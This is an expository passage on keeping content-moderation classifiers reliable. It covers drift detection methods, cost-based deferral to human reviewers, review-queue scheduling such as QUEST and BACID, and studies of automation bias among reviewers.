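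Appeals can reveal wrongful removals, but they arrive late. The user has to notice the removal and object, and then someone has to review the case, often when a crisis has already lengthened the queue. The results also depend on who appeals. If 10% of users appeal when the platform wrongly removes their post, but only 2% appeal when the removal was correct, the share of appeals that succeed will be higher than the share of removals that were wrong, even if reviewers always decide correctly.

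| | Baseline | News footage | New slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct removals | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| Appeals | 56 | 136 | 62 |
| Overturn rate | 36% | 74% | 32% |

The overturn rate doubles when the platform removes harmless news footage. Appeals also showed a fall in accuracy at YouTube in 2020, when the company relied more heavily on software. When the new slang appears, however, the overturn rate falls slightly even though the software misses far more abuse.

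The rate is also a poor estimate of precision. In the baseline column, 36% of appealed removals were mistakes, compared with 10% of all removals. If people in one country rarely appeal because they don't expect an answer, the platform may see little sign of trouble there. If software rejects appeals without human review, as in the Al-Shifa case, its mistakes count as correct decisions.

### Alarms that need no labels

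Because labels take time, engineers also look for warning signs in the posts and the model's scores. The simplest method measures how different the new text is from the old. Software counts short sequences of letters in both and compares their frequencies, P and Q, often using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JS(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

The distance is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the texts have no sequences in common. It rises with large changes of subject, whether or not they cause mistakes, but hardly rises with rare abuse. If 1,000 of a million posts switched to slang that shared no letter sequences with anything else on the platform, the distance would be only about 0.02.

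Another method tracks the model's scores. If the average score or the share of flagged posts changes, so has either the content or the software. Engineers can also calculate the entropy of each score p, a measure of the model's uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the score is 0.5, about 0.47 when it is 0.9, and 0.08 when it is 0.99. Rising average entropy means that more posts have scores near 0.5. But when a model confidently mistakes an insult for a harmless word, both the score and the entropy are low. Average entropy is also a weaker signal for language models whose scores cluster near 0 and 1.

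Engineers can also use changes in the share of flagged posts to estimate how common violations have become. This method, label-shift estimation, starts from a confusion matrix, a table of correct and incorrect decisions. The matrix in the baseline example shows that the software catches 90% of violations and wrongly removes 0.02% of harmless posts. Engineers can use these rates in the same correction as for a labelling model, with m as the share of posts removed. The table shows the correction applied to three of the earlier examples.

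| | Posts removed | Estimated violations | True violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations fall by half | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless news footage | 2,800 | 2,890 | 2,000 |
| New slang | 2,300 | 2,330 | 3,000 |

The estimate is exact when only the number of violations changes. In the other two cases, the error rates have changed too, so the estimate counts harmless footage as a rise in violence and misses most of the abuse in slang. The calculation does not show which of the three cases applies.

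### DriftGuard

Xin and colleagues' *DriftGuard* combines several of these signals. It compares a batch of old comments with a batch of new ones using five kinds of monitor, which together produce seven figures. If any figure exceeds its threshold, the system raises an alarm and updates the model.

The researchers tested it in two experiments. In the first, they trained a small classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of comments on news articles, and tested it on comments from 2017. In the second, they trained it on a different set of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech and harmless text designed to be hard for classifiers. In the table, "change" is the new batch's figure minus the old batch's.

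| Monitor | Figure | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | JS distance between letter sequences | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Attacks on identity groups | Change in their share of comments | 0.005 | 0.033, alarm | No data |
| Attacks on identity groups | Change in mean severity score | 0.01 | 0.031, alarm | No data |
| Uncertainty | Change in mean H(p) | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.219, alarm |
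| Toxic risk | Change in mean p | 0.03 | −0.001 | 0.141, alarm |
| Toxic risk | Change in share flagged | Not given | −0.001 | 0.165, alarm |
| Missed violations | Change in (missed toxic comments / all comments) | 0.005 | 0.012, alarm | 0.131, alarm |

Xin and colleagues conclude that a platform needs several monitors, because text distance never raised an alarm. But on Civil Comments, all three monitors that raised an alarm relied on human labels. The missed-violations monitor used the true labels, and the two identity monitors used the dataset's annotations of attacks on identity groups. All four measures that a platform could calculate without labels stayed below their thresholds. The researchers suggest that a live system could replace true labels with delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but they didn't test either.

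Three label-free figures did raise alarms on DynaHate, but that was an easier test because the researchers had moved the classifier to a completely different dataset. Real platforms usually change more gradually, as Civil Comments did.

Raising an alarm when any one figure is too high also makes false alarms more common. If seven independent figures each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 30% of batches would trigger one. The figures here overlap, so the real rate would probably be lower, but the experiments don't measure it.

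After an alarm, DriftGuard trains the model further on 800 recent comments. The target mix is 35% toxic comments the model is likely to miss, 25% attacks on identity groups it is likely to miss, 25% harmless comments it is likely to flag, and 15% comments with high entropy. Someone has to label recent comments before the system can select them this way. Recall on toxic comments rose from 0.845 to 0.878 on Civil Comments and from 0.711 to 0.852 on DynaHate.

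The published accuracy figures imply that the updated model still wrongly flagged about 21% of harmless comments on Civil Comments, so it found more abuse without flagging more harmless comments. On DynaHate, the share of harmless comments it wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to about 71%. Some of the much larger gain in recall there came from flagging more comments overall, both abusive and harmless.

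It's also unclear how much the careful choice of comments helped. A simpler update, using 800 randomly chosen comments, half toxic and half harmless, gave lower recall on both datasets (0.850 and 0.817). Yet the paper reports that this update missed fewer violations as a share of all comments. On a single set of comments, lower recall always means more missed violations, so the two results can't both describe the same test data.

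### Using disagreement between models

An alarm based on text distance can go off when the subject changes harmlessly. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to avoid this by measuring disagreement between models. If several models that did equally well on the old data give different answers on the new data, some of them must be wrong.

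Their method, D3M, creates these models with little computation by varying only the last layer of a neural network. During training, the network learns a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. The software then draws many sets of predictions from that range and counts how often each set disagrees with the model's average prediction. It records the highest disagreement rate and repeats the process on many samples of old data to get a range of normal values. Once the model is in use, the software calculates the same figure for new, unlabelled data and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the normal values.

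The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where they knew accuracy had fallen, none of which involved moderation. With 50 new examples at a time, it detected the fall in 69% of tests on heart-disease records, 74% on everyday photographs and 99% on images of tissue from cancer patients. A method based on label shift detected it in 46%, 12% and 87%. Detectron, an older disagreement method, did better than D3M on the heart-disease records and photographs, but it needs the original training data and must train new models for every check. D3M's results also varied widely between runs on the heart-disease records.

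Nguyen and colleagues also prove that when a change in the data does no harm, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen limit, and that with enough data the method detects many kinds of harmful change with high probability. But the proof is for an idealized version that searches through every model that fits the old data well, while the practical version only samples some of them. The proof also assumes that the correct answer for any given input has stayed the same.

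In moderation, that assumption excludes new rules and words with new meanings. Suppose every version of a model has learned that "country girl" means a girl from the country. When people start using it as an insult, all the versions still agree because they make the same mistake.

### When labels are indispensable

Text distance, scores, entropy and disagreement depend only on the posts and the model. If the only change is in p(y|x), the probability that label y is correct for post x, these measures stay the same apart from random variation, even if half the model's decisions are now wrong. A better formula based on the same inputs would have the same limit.

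*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data based on a survey about mental health in technology companies. The researchers' classifier predicted whether people had sought treatment, relying heavily on whether they said their mental health interfered with their work. In 20 steps, the researchers weakened the link between that answer and treatment without changing how often people gave each answer to the other questions. Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

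None of the label-free monitors gave a reliable alarm. One never fired. Another, which looked for the largest change in any of the 22 input variables, fired at 14 of the 21 points measured, including two near the start when precision had hardly changed. Since the simulation left the inputs alone, those alarms were noise. The simulation shows how much precision can fall without any change in the inputs, but the result follows from its design, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

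Lafrance and colleagues also tested an alarm that used labels and fired when precision dropped by more than five percentage points. With immediate labels, it first fired after about 10 days of simulated time. When labels arrived a week late, it fired after about 17 days, and when they arrived a month late, it hadn't fired by the time the simulation ended at about five weeks. A platform that waits for appeals has a similar delay. It can shorten the delay by sending a random sample straight to reviewers instead of putting it at the back of the ordinary queue.

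Software can help decide when people should label more items. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate accuracy during gradual changes. The method matches new items with similar ones from the previous period, then matches those with items from the period before, and so on back to the original labelled data. The possible error grows with each step. When the estimate becomes too uncertain, the software selects the items that contribute most to the uncertainty for people to label. In one experiment on artificial data, the method tracked a decline in accuracy that estimates based on the model's own confidence missed. However, it assumes that similar items in consecutive periods have similar correct answers, and a new moderation rule can make that assumption false overnight.

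A platform needs fresh human labels whenever it changes a rule or suspects that a word's meaning has changed. It also needs them after an alarm, to find out which mistakes have become more common. An influx of harmless war footage or of forbidden propaganda may trigger the same alarm, but raising the removal threshold would reduce wrongful removals of the footage and leave more of the propaganda up.

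Fresh labels are also necessary when no alarm has fired, because without them nobody can confirm that the classifier is still working well. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a monitor for safety classifiers that triggers an audit with fresh labels only after an alarm. These audits can also use up the supply of labels. In one simulated episode involving disinformation, 13 audits used all 3,720 fresh labels.

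The alternative is to keep labeling a small random sample even when nothing seems wrong. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) combines such a sample with label-free monitors. The monitors estimate what kind of change is under way, and the labels, even when they arrive late, give an upper limit on current risk. The system then chooses a response that fits its budget. In tests with delayed labels, it had fewer safety violations and recovered faster than systems that only raised alarms or retrained on a fixed schedule.

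## Which cases go to reviewers when their time is limited

The people who label samples to measure accuracy often also decide borderline posts, so time spent on one task leaves less for the other. A platform needs a way to compare the value of different reviews. It can start by rating how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### The cost of a review and the cost of a mistake

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, M the cost of a missed violation and W the cost of a wrongful removal. If the software leaves the post up, the expected cost is pM. If it removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. Without a reviewer, the best the software can do is choose the cheaper option. If a review costs R and the reviewer always decides correctly, the platform should send the post to a reviewer when

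min(pM, (1 − p)W) > R

Suppose a missed violation counts as a loss of 10, a wrongful removal as 5 and a review as 1. Leaving a post up has a higher expected loss than reviewing it when p is above 0.1, and removing it has a higher expected loss than reviewing it when p is below 0.8, so reviewers get the posts between 0.1 and 0.8. The football caption, with a score of 0.70, is one of them. Its expected loss is 7 if it is left up and 1.5 if it is removed, so a review, with a loss of 1, is slightly better than automatic removal.

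R includes more than wages. When every reviewer is busy, checking one post means not checking another, so R also includes the loss on the other post. If scarcity raises R to 3, reviewers get only the posts with p between 0.3 and 0.4, and the software removes the football post. If scores were spread evenly, that would be one-seventh as many cases as before. The expected loss from an automatic decision is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 3.33 whether the post is left up or removed. If R is higher than that, no post is worth reviewing.

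M and W can differ between kinds of post. If M is 100 for a missed threat of violence, reviewers should see possible threats that score as low as 0.01, or as low as 0.03 when R is 3.

Nobody can measure exactly how bad a missed violation or a wrongful removal is compared with the burden of a review, but a platform that sets thresholds implicitly assigns values to both. In the earlier example, a platform sent posts scored from 0.60 up to 0.95 to reviewers. Under the rule, those thresholds make sense only if a missed violation is 1.67 times as bad as the burden of a review and a wrongful removal is 20 times as bad. The platform has in effect decided that a wrongful removal is 12 times as bad as a missed violation, perhaps without anyone having discussed it.

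### New abuse with a low score

The rule depends on p being right. Suppose the software gives a score of 0.02 to posts with a new insult, although half of them break the platform's rules. It then estimates the expected harm of leaving each post up at 0.2, well below the level that justifies a review. The true figure is 5, and the expected harm of removing the post is 2.5, so each post is worth a reviewer's time. But reviewers never see these posts, so they can't provide the labels that would correct the score.

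*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in systems that pass a language model's doubtful answers to an expert. If a few early checks make the model look more reliable than it is at some level of confidence, the system may stop passing on answers at that level and never correct the overestimate.

Their algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as evidence accumulates. In a run of 50,000 questions, ten correct answers out of ten give an estimate of only about 27%, and 100 out of 100 give about 88%. This helps at the start, when labels are scarce, but it doesn't help much with the new insult, because the algorithm assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If reviewers have already labelled thousands of harmless posts that scored 0.02, the estimated accuracy at that score will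 be high, and the algorithm will apply the same estimate to posts with the new insult that score 0.02.

Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match fresh labels, has a similar weakness. Suppose 10,000 posts a day score 0.02 and 200 of them break the rules, so the score is correct. The new insult adds 200 posts a day with the same score, and 100 of these break the rules. Now 300 of 10,200 posts break the rules, and recalibration raises the score to about 0.03. The scores are correct on average again, but posts with the new insult still score far below the review threshold of 0.1.

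Another remedy is a detector of unfamiliar input, which sends posts to a reviewer if they differ too much from the training data. It can catch a new word or a new kind of footage, but it also flags many harmless posts that are also new. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts contain new slang, and the detector flags 90% of them and 1% of all other posts. Reviewers get 10,890 posts, about 91 hours of work at 30 seconds each, and only 8% contain the slang. In the week of an earthquake, the detector might flag far more harmless posts. It will also miss an old word that has become an insult, because the word is familiar.

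A better detector can't remove this problem entirely. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper about software that learns by imitation, reviews theoretical results on data that can change in any way. No method can guarantee accuracy under such changes unless it makes assumptions about them or declines to decide some cases. On a platform, people then have to decide those cases.

The remedy that depends least on the software is to send a small random share of all posts to reviewers, whatever their scores. If the share is s and n posts of a new kind have appeared, the chance that reviewers have seen at least one is

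1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Random review works well for common problems but badly for rare ones, however serious they are. In the earlier example, 700 posts a day in new slang stay up. If reviewers check one post in 1,000 at random, they have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one of these posts on the first day and a 99% chance within a week. For a rarer kind of abuse, with only 20 posts a day, the chance is only about 45% after a month.

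On a platform with a million posts a day, reviewing 1,000 of them at random takes about eight hours of reviewers' time. The cost rule would reject nearly all of these reviews, because almost every post is harmless and the rule counts only the benefit of reviewing that one post. But a single label can lead someone to search for a new word and stop hundreds of violations. At 10 each, the 700 posts missed each day cost 7,000, while the 1,000 random reviews cost 1,000. A week of random review recovers its cost if reviewers discover the word one day sooner.

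If engineers use these labels to recalibrate the scores, they have to weight them as in stratified sampling. When reviewers see every post scored between 0.1 and 0.8 but only one in 1,000 of the rest, a label from outside that range counts 1,000 times as much as one from inside it, and so does any mistake in it.

A platform can also choose low-scoring posts less randomly. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a program that regularly searches Facebook for posts to check, based on their type, classifier score and view count. Mistakes fell as the share of posts checked rose, though the published graph has no usable scale. The cost rule supports checking popular posts. If a post has ten times the usual audience, the harm from missing a violation might be 100 instead of 10, so even a score of 0.02 would justify a review.

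### Learning to defer

The cost rule determines which cases a classifier hands over, without changing the classifier itself. In learning to defer, engineers train the software to either decide a case or pass it to a person, based partly on how well the person is likely to do.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, contrasts deferral with human oversight. A human overseer sees the software's verdict and accepts or rejects it. With deferral, a separate part of the system chooses whether the software or the person makes the decision.

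For a post x with correct label y, let f(x) be the software's decision and h(x) the reviewer's. In a simple version, the loss is

- 1 if the software decides and f(x) ≠ y, and 0 if it decides correctly
- c if the reviewer decides correctly, and 1 + c if h(x) ≠ y

where c is the cost of using a reviewer. Training looks for the classifier and the deferral rule that together give the lowest average loss. In practice, engineers replace this loss with a smoother one, because sudden jumps between 0 and 1 make it very hard to optimize.

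The best rule is to defer a case when the software's chance of error is greater than the reviewer's chance of error plus c, the penalty for deferring. Suppose c is 0.05. If the software is wrong about 5% of spam and reviewers are wrong about 4%, the software should keep the spam, because 0.04 plus 0.05 is more than 0.05. If the software is wrong about 30% of posts with reclaimed slurs and reviewers are wrong about 10%, those posts should go to reviewers. But if the only reviewers on shift don't know the community and are wrong about 28% of these posts, the software should keep them, because 0.28 plus 0.05 is more than 0.30. A rule based only on the software's uncertainty would not account for this difference between reviewers.

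To train such a system, engineers need examples with both the correct label and a reviewer's decision, and future cases need to resemble those examples. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes a fixed distribution of cases, and that changes in the experts' behavior or availability would require a different model. In a crisis, a platform faces both new kinds of posts and a shortage of reviewers.

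Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier methods for deciding which cases go to a person treat that person's reliability as constant, although people get tired. Their system uses an expert's recent results to predict how reliable that person will be on the next case. They tested it on tasks that included hate speech detection. A platform using it would need to know soon after each review whether the reviewer was right, which usually means having someone else check.

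A deferral rule is also a model trained on old data, so it has learned where the classifier used to make mistakes. If new slang looks like the harmless chat that the classifier always handled well, the rule won't defer it to reviewers.

### Deciding in advance where to trust the software

Conditional delegation gives people more direct control. Before the software goes into use, they specify which kinds of posts they trust it to judge. The software decides only those, and the rest can go to a reviewer or another model.

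Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* because moderators of a Reddit forum had asked them to turn off a version of their classifier. They had installed it to report toxic comments, but it reported so many harmless comments that the moderators no longer wanted it.

The researchers trained the classifier on 70,000 Wikipedia comments and tested it on 23,000 others. They also tested it on 22,000 Reddit comments to see how it handled unfamiliar data. Its F1 fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to about 0.6 on Reddit. Even when only comments with high scores were reported, using a threshold of 0.93, precision on Reddit was only 0.58, or about seven wrongful reports for every ten correct ones.

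They then recruited 240 crowdworkers, half for each site, and asked each to write at least ten rules. Three-quarters wrote delegation rules. Each of these named a word, and the system reported a comment if it contained the word and the classifier labeled it toxic. The other participants wrote ordinary keyword rules, which reported every comment containing the word, like the rules Reddit moderators write in a tool called AutoModerator. Participants could search the comments to try out a word, and those writing delegation rules could see the classifier's labels. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

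On both sites, the delegation rules had higher precision than the classifier alone. On Wikipedia, they also beat the keyword rules. One of the most successful words in the Wikipedia delegation rules was "you", which would have been useless as a keyword rule but worked for delegation because the classifier was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

On Reddit, delegation was no better than the keyword rules. One group had also seen a list of the 15 words that most often influenced the classifier, and the combined precision of its rules was significantly lower than that of the keyword rules. The list included a common swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments. More than half of the people writing delegation rules for Reddit chose this word, but it wasn't among the ten most popular choices for keyword rules. Seeing the list seems to have encouraged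 people to use its words in their own rules.

The participants didn't seem to notice how much worse the classifier was on Reddit. They rated their trust in it at about 3.6 out of 5 on average, with no significant difference between the two sites. This is a serious weakness in a method that depends on people knowing when to trust the software, though experienced moderators might have judged the classifier's reliability more accurately than crowdworkers who spent about ten minutes on the task.

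The precision gains also don't account for toxic comments that the rules missed. In the experiment, nothing happened to comments that no rule covered, so participants lost nothing when they missed toxic comments that used other words. On a real platform, reviewers would have to check the uncovered comments or accept that many violations would stay up. The study didn't measure how much work checking them would take.

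Delegation rules can go out of date, just as a classifier can. If a word gains a harmless meaning, the system will still follow the rule and accept the classifier's output for that word. But a moderator who notices can delete the rule at once, without collecting labels or retraining the classifier.

### What a short surge does to the queue

All of these methods can send reviewers more cases than they have time for. Suppose reviewers can handle 10,000 cases a day and normally receive 9,500. News breaks, and for three days they receive 50% more, or 14,250 a day. The queue grows by 4,250 a day and reaches 12,750.

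After the surge, reviewers can handle only 500 extra cases a day, so they need more than 25 days to clear a backlog that built up in three days. If they take cases in order of arrival, a post that arrives at the end of the surge waits about 31 hours. If they take urgent cases first, some of the others may wait for weeks. A second surge within the month would add to the remaining backlog.

A small change in capacity or in the number of new cases makes a large difference to the recovery.

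| After the surge | Extra cases cleared per day | Days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 25.5 |
| 5% more reviewing time | 1,000 | 12.8 |
| 10% fewer new cases | 1,450 | 8.8 |
| 10% more reviewing time | 1,500 | 8.5 |

The platform could avoid the backlog by sending reviewers only 10,000 cases a day during the surge. The software would then decide the other 12,750 by itself, while it was probably making more mistakes than usual.

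Queues can become slow even without a surge. In a simple queue with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from arrival to decision is the average review time divided by (1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. In Makhijani and colleagues' simulated review centre, reviewers went from 96.4% to 99.6% busy, which cut their spare time from 3.6% to 0.4%. The formula predicts that decisions will take nine times as long, and in the simulation they took seven times as long. That 3.6% of spare time keeps the queue short, though a manager may see it as waste.

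### Which case to review next

When there is a backlog, the order of review matters a lot. Facebook built its QUEST simulator partly to test different orders without trying them on real users. A live experiment would be hard to interpret because the same reviewers work on several queues, so changing one affects the others.

QUEST simulates content review by replaying past cases. Its inputs include when each case arrived, how long the review took, how many views the post was getting, and which reviewers were logged in and what skills they had. Each simulated reviewer takes the highest-priority case that matches their skills. Facebook's engineers can repeat the same week with more cases, fewer reviewers or a different order, and compare the results. But they simulate a surge by resampling old cases, so it doesn't include unfamiliar footage that takes longer to judge.

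To compare orders, they use a measure called review value, the harm a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. It depends on the severity of the violation, the predicted views and the review time. In one test, the engineers ranked posts by

predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that a post is about civic matters, health or COVID, and each w is the extra weight for that topic. With a weight of 4, a post that has 1,000 predicted views and a 50% chance of being about health counts as if it had 2,000. It then moves ahead of an ordinary post with 1,800. Higher weights meant that reviewers checked more of the widely viewed posts on these topics and fewer widely viewed posts overall. A weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain for the chosen topics at a modest cost to the rest.

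Another test compared whether reviewers should finish the most important group of queues before starting the next or split their time between groups 60:40. Finishing the most important group first prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, but the split did better when there was more capacity. With the first method, reviewers may also never reach the lowest queue. If that queue is for a small language, its speakers may have no human review until the shortage ends.

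*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem caused by uncertainty in predicted views. Two of the four researchers work at Meta. The paper describes three ways platforms order cases for review: by the probability of a violation, by that probability times the latest views, and by that probability times the predicted remaining views.

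In a simplified version of their example, reviewers can check one post an hour, and one text post and one video arrive every hour. The text post does 2 units of harm an hour for five hours. The video does 3 units in its first hour. After that, half of the videos do no more harm, and the other half do 6 units an hour for four more hours. A new video is doing more harm than a new text post (3 units an hour against 2) and is expected to do more in total (15 against 10), so reviewers who rank posts by either measure check every new video and never check a text post. The average harm is then 10 units an hour.

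Reviewers do better to wait an hour and then check only the videos that have become popular. They can then spend half their time on text posts, and the harm falls to 8 units an hour, although every video now does some harm before a reviewer looks at it.

For real platforms, Gocmen and colleagues suggest ranking posts by

probability of a violation × (latest views + predicted remaining views, up to a cap)

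The cap keeps posts with a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the queue. Suppose one post has a 1% chance of getting a million more views and will otherwise get none, while another will certainly get 5,000. Without a cap, the first post counts as 10,000 views and is reviewed first. A cap of 20,000 reduces that to 200, so the second post goes first. If the first post starts to spread, its predicted views rise and it moves up the queue.

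In simulations using real YouTube viewing figures, this order cut views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with the existing orders, which means reviewers could prevent the same harm in 11% to 20% fewer hours. The researchers had to invent the violation probabilities, so the saving on a real platform could differ, but the advantage remained when they made the probabilities inaccurate.

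Ranking by views doesn't suit appeals. A post that the software has wrongly removed gets no views, so it would go to the bottom of the queue. A platform needs to estimate how many people would have seen the post, or keep a separate queue for appeals.

### Letting the queue set the price of a review

The cost rule used a fixed R, but the real cost of a review changes with the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng account for this in their algorithm BACID (Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay). It sends a post for review if the loss that a review could avoid is greater than the estimated loss from delaying other posts.

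The algorithm divides posts into K types. For type k, let r be the expected loss per hour from the better of the two automatic decisions, leaving the post up or removing it. This is the same minimum as in the cost rule. Let ℓ be the number of hours for which people view the post. The avoidable loss is then rℓ, and BACID sends the post to a reviewer if

βrℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β, which converts the loss into a queue length, is 1/√(Kℓ) if all types have the same lifetime. When a reviewer becomes free, BACID chooses the type with the most posts waiting, giving preference to types that take less time to review, and takes the oldest post of that type.

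An example from Lykouris and Weng shows why a platform can't rely entirely on software or entirely on people. One post arrives every hour, and a reviewer takes two hours on average to check it. Suppose each post gets views for 100 hours, and an automatic decision has an expected loss of 1 unit an hour.

If the software decides everything, each post causes a loss of 100 units. If every post goes to the reviewer, the queue grows by one post every two hours. After about 100 hours it holds 50 posts, so a new post waits 100 hours, by which time nobody is viewing it. From then on, the reviewer sees only posts that no longer matter, so losses are about as high as with no reviewer.

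In this example, BACID's rule sets a limit of 10, so it sends a post for review only when 10 or fewer are waiting. The reviewer handles half the posts, as before, but gets to them while people are still viewing them. The table compares the results with an ideal system that has the same reviewer but no delays. The figures for human review and BACID are long-run values calculated from the example.

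| Policy | Loss per hour | Loss above the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal system | 50 | 0 |
| Software decides everything | 100 | 50 |
| A person reviews everything | About 100 | About 50 |
| BACID | About 61 | About 11 |

The loss above the ideal is called regret. Lykouris and Weng prove that in this example it is at least rℓ/2 with software alone and at least rℓ/6 with human review of everything. Both grow in proportion to how long people view a post. BACID's regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of that time, and Lykouris and Weng prove that no fixed rule in a broad class can do better than a square root in every case. If people viewed the posts for 10,000 hours instead of 100, regret would rise from 50 to 5,000 with software alone, but only from about 11 to about 101 with BACID.

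These guarantees also hold when the number of posts and reviewers changes. In one simulation, the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two, and was at two for a fifth of the time. BACID's regret stayed close to zero and was much lower than that of five simpler policies. One of the five used the changing arrival rates and staffing levels but not the actual queue length, so a good forecast wasn't a substitute for tracking the queue.

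### When some kinds of post never get a label

This version of BACID is given the average harm of each type of post. A real platform has to estimate it from reviews, and Lykouris and Weng show that a common method for doing so can fail completely. This method assigns each type the highest avoidable loss that is plausible from the labels so far. Types with few labels therefore get higher priority for review, and the extra reviews are meant to correct the estimate.

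In the researchers' example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. People view text posts for much longer, so mistakes about them are more serious, and the queue of text posts is always longer than the queue of videos. Reviewers therefore spend all their time on text. With no labels for videos, the software estimates their harm at zero and leaves them all up. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, about 38,000 videos arrived and reviewers checked none.

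A few labels would have been enough to show that most videos should come down. The algorithm did not account for this benefit because, like the cost rule, it valued each review only for the post being reviewed. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue that holds one post. If that queue is empty and the labels don't yet show whether a type of post is harmful on average, the next post of that type goes there and gets the next available review. Fewer posts need this treatment as labels accumulate, so it takes little time away from ordinary cases.

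Lykouris and Weng prefer this to reserving some reviewers for labelling, because a fixed reserve can waste time when the ordinary queue is long. That's a good argument when the platform knows which types it is unsure about. But the method depends on the harm of each type staying the same. If the software puts a new insult in the same type as harmless gossip, and reviewers have already labelled thousands of gossip posts, the type looks certain and the insult gets no special review. Lykouris and Weng leave changing harm as an open problem, and for now, having reviewers check a small random sample is the safer way to find it.

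They also assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers instead misjudge 10% of violations and 10% of harmless posts, and the costs are still 10, 5 and 1, the range worth reviewing shrinks from 0.1–0.8 to about 0.16–0.64. The football post at 0.70 then no longer goes to a reviewer. If scarcity has also raised the cost of a review to 3, no post is worth reviewing.

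## How reliable reviewers are when the machine is wrong

A reviewer who misjudges 10% of posts can still correct most of the software's mistakes, as long as the two make mistakes on different posts. Their mistakes are more likely to overlap if the reviewer has seen the software's verdict and trusts it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, is most harmful when the software is getting worse, because more of its suggestions are wrong.

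In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts through an imitation of Facebook's reporting form. Each person saw 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law, and had to choose the law that applied. One group worked without AI, a second saw a single AI suggestion with a short reason, and a third saw AI arguments for and against several laws. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

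When the AI was wrong, 46.0% of people with a single suggestion still chose the correct law, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions misled people most when they were close to correct, such as the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. People rejected irrelevant laws more easily.

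If a is the share of AI suggestions that are right, people's overall accuracy is 0.867a + 0.460(1 − a) with the single suggestion and 0.820a + 0.740(1 − a) with the arguments.

| Suggestions that are right | Accuracy with a single suggestion | Accuracy with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 82% |
| 86% | 81% | 81% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% |

A platform that tested both designs while its software was working well might choose the single suggestion, which loses far more accuracy when the software degrades. The calculation assumes that people don't grow more suspicious as the suggestions get worse. It also shows that at 95%, the software alone would be more accurate than either group.

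Showing people arguments on both sides slows their decisions. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with these arguments and 204 seconds with a single suggestion. A review centre that is already 96% busy couldn't absorb a 16% increase in time per decision. The participants were members of the public choosing between laws, and trained moderators might resist bad suggestions better.

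### Whether people notice that the model is out of its depth

In theory, people should do better relative to software on cases unlike its training data, because the software becomes less accurate and a person may see that a learned pattern no longer makes sense. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, using three prediction tasks with 1,296 crowdworkers per task.

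Two tasks used records of criminal defendants, and the third was to identify a person's profession from a biography. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers left young defendants and short biographies out of the models' training data. Each participant then judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows how people and models did separately.

| Task | Familiar cases: people / model | Unfamiliar cases: people / model |
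|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of pretrial release | 60.9% / 68.4% | 55.9% / 55.0% |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0% / 65.5% | 54.5% / 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% / 84.1% | 68.4% / 76.6% |

People with AI help did worse than the model alone on familiar cases in every task. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, but people still didn't reliably beat the model. In the two criminal-justice tasks, the gap narrowed because the model lost more accuracy than people did. Neither did much better there than random guessing, which would have scored 50%.

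For pretrial release, participants were less likely to give the same wrong answer as the model when the case was unfamiliar. The same drop appeared among participants who never saw the model's answers, so it came from people's own judgments overlapping less with the model's errors, not from people catching its mistakes. Seeing the model's answers generally made people more likely to repeat the wrong ones.

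By contrast, *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), a study by Chiang and Yin, found that people relied on the model more on unfamiliar data, where it performed worse. Lai and colleagues, who report this result, describe it as surprising.

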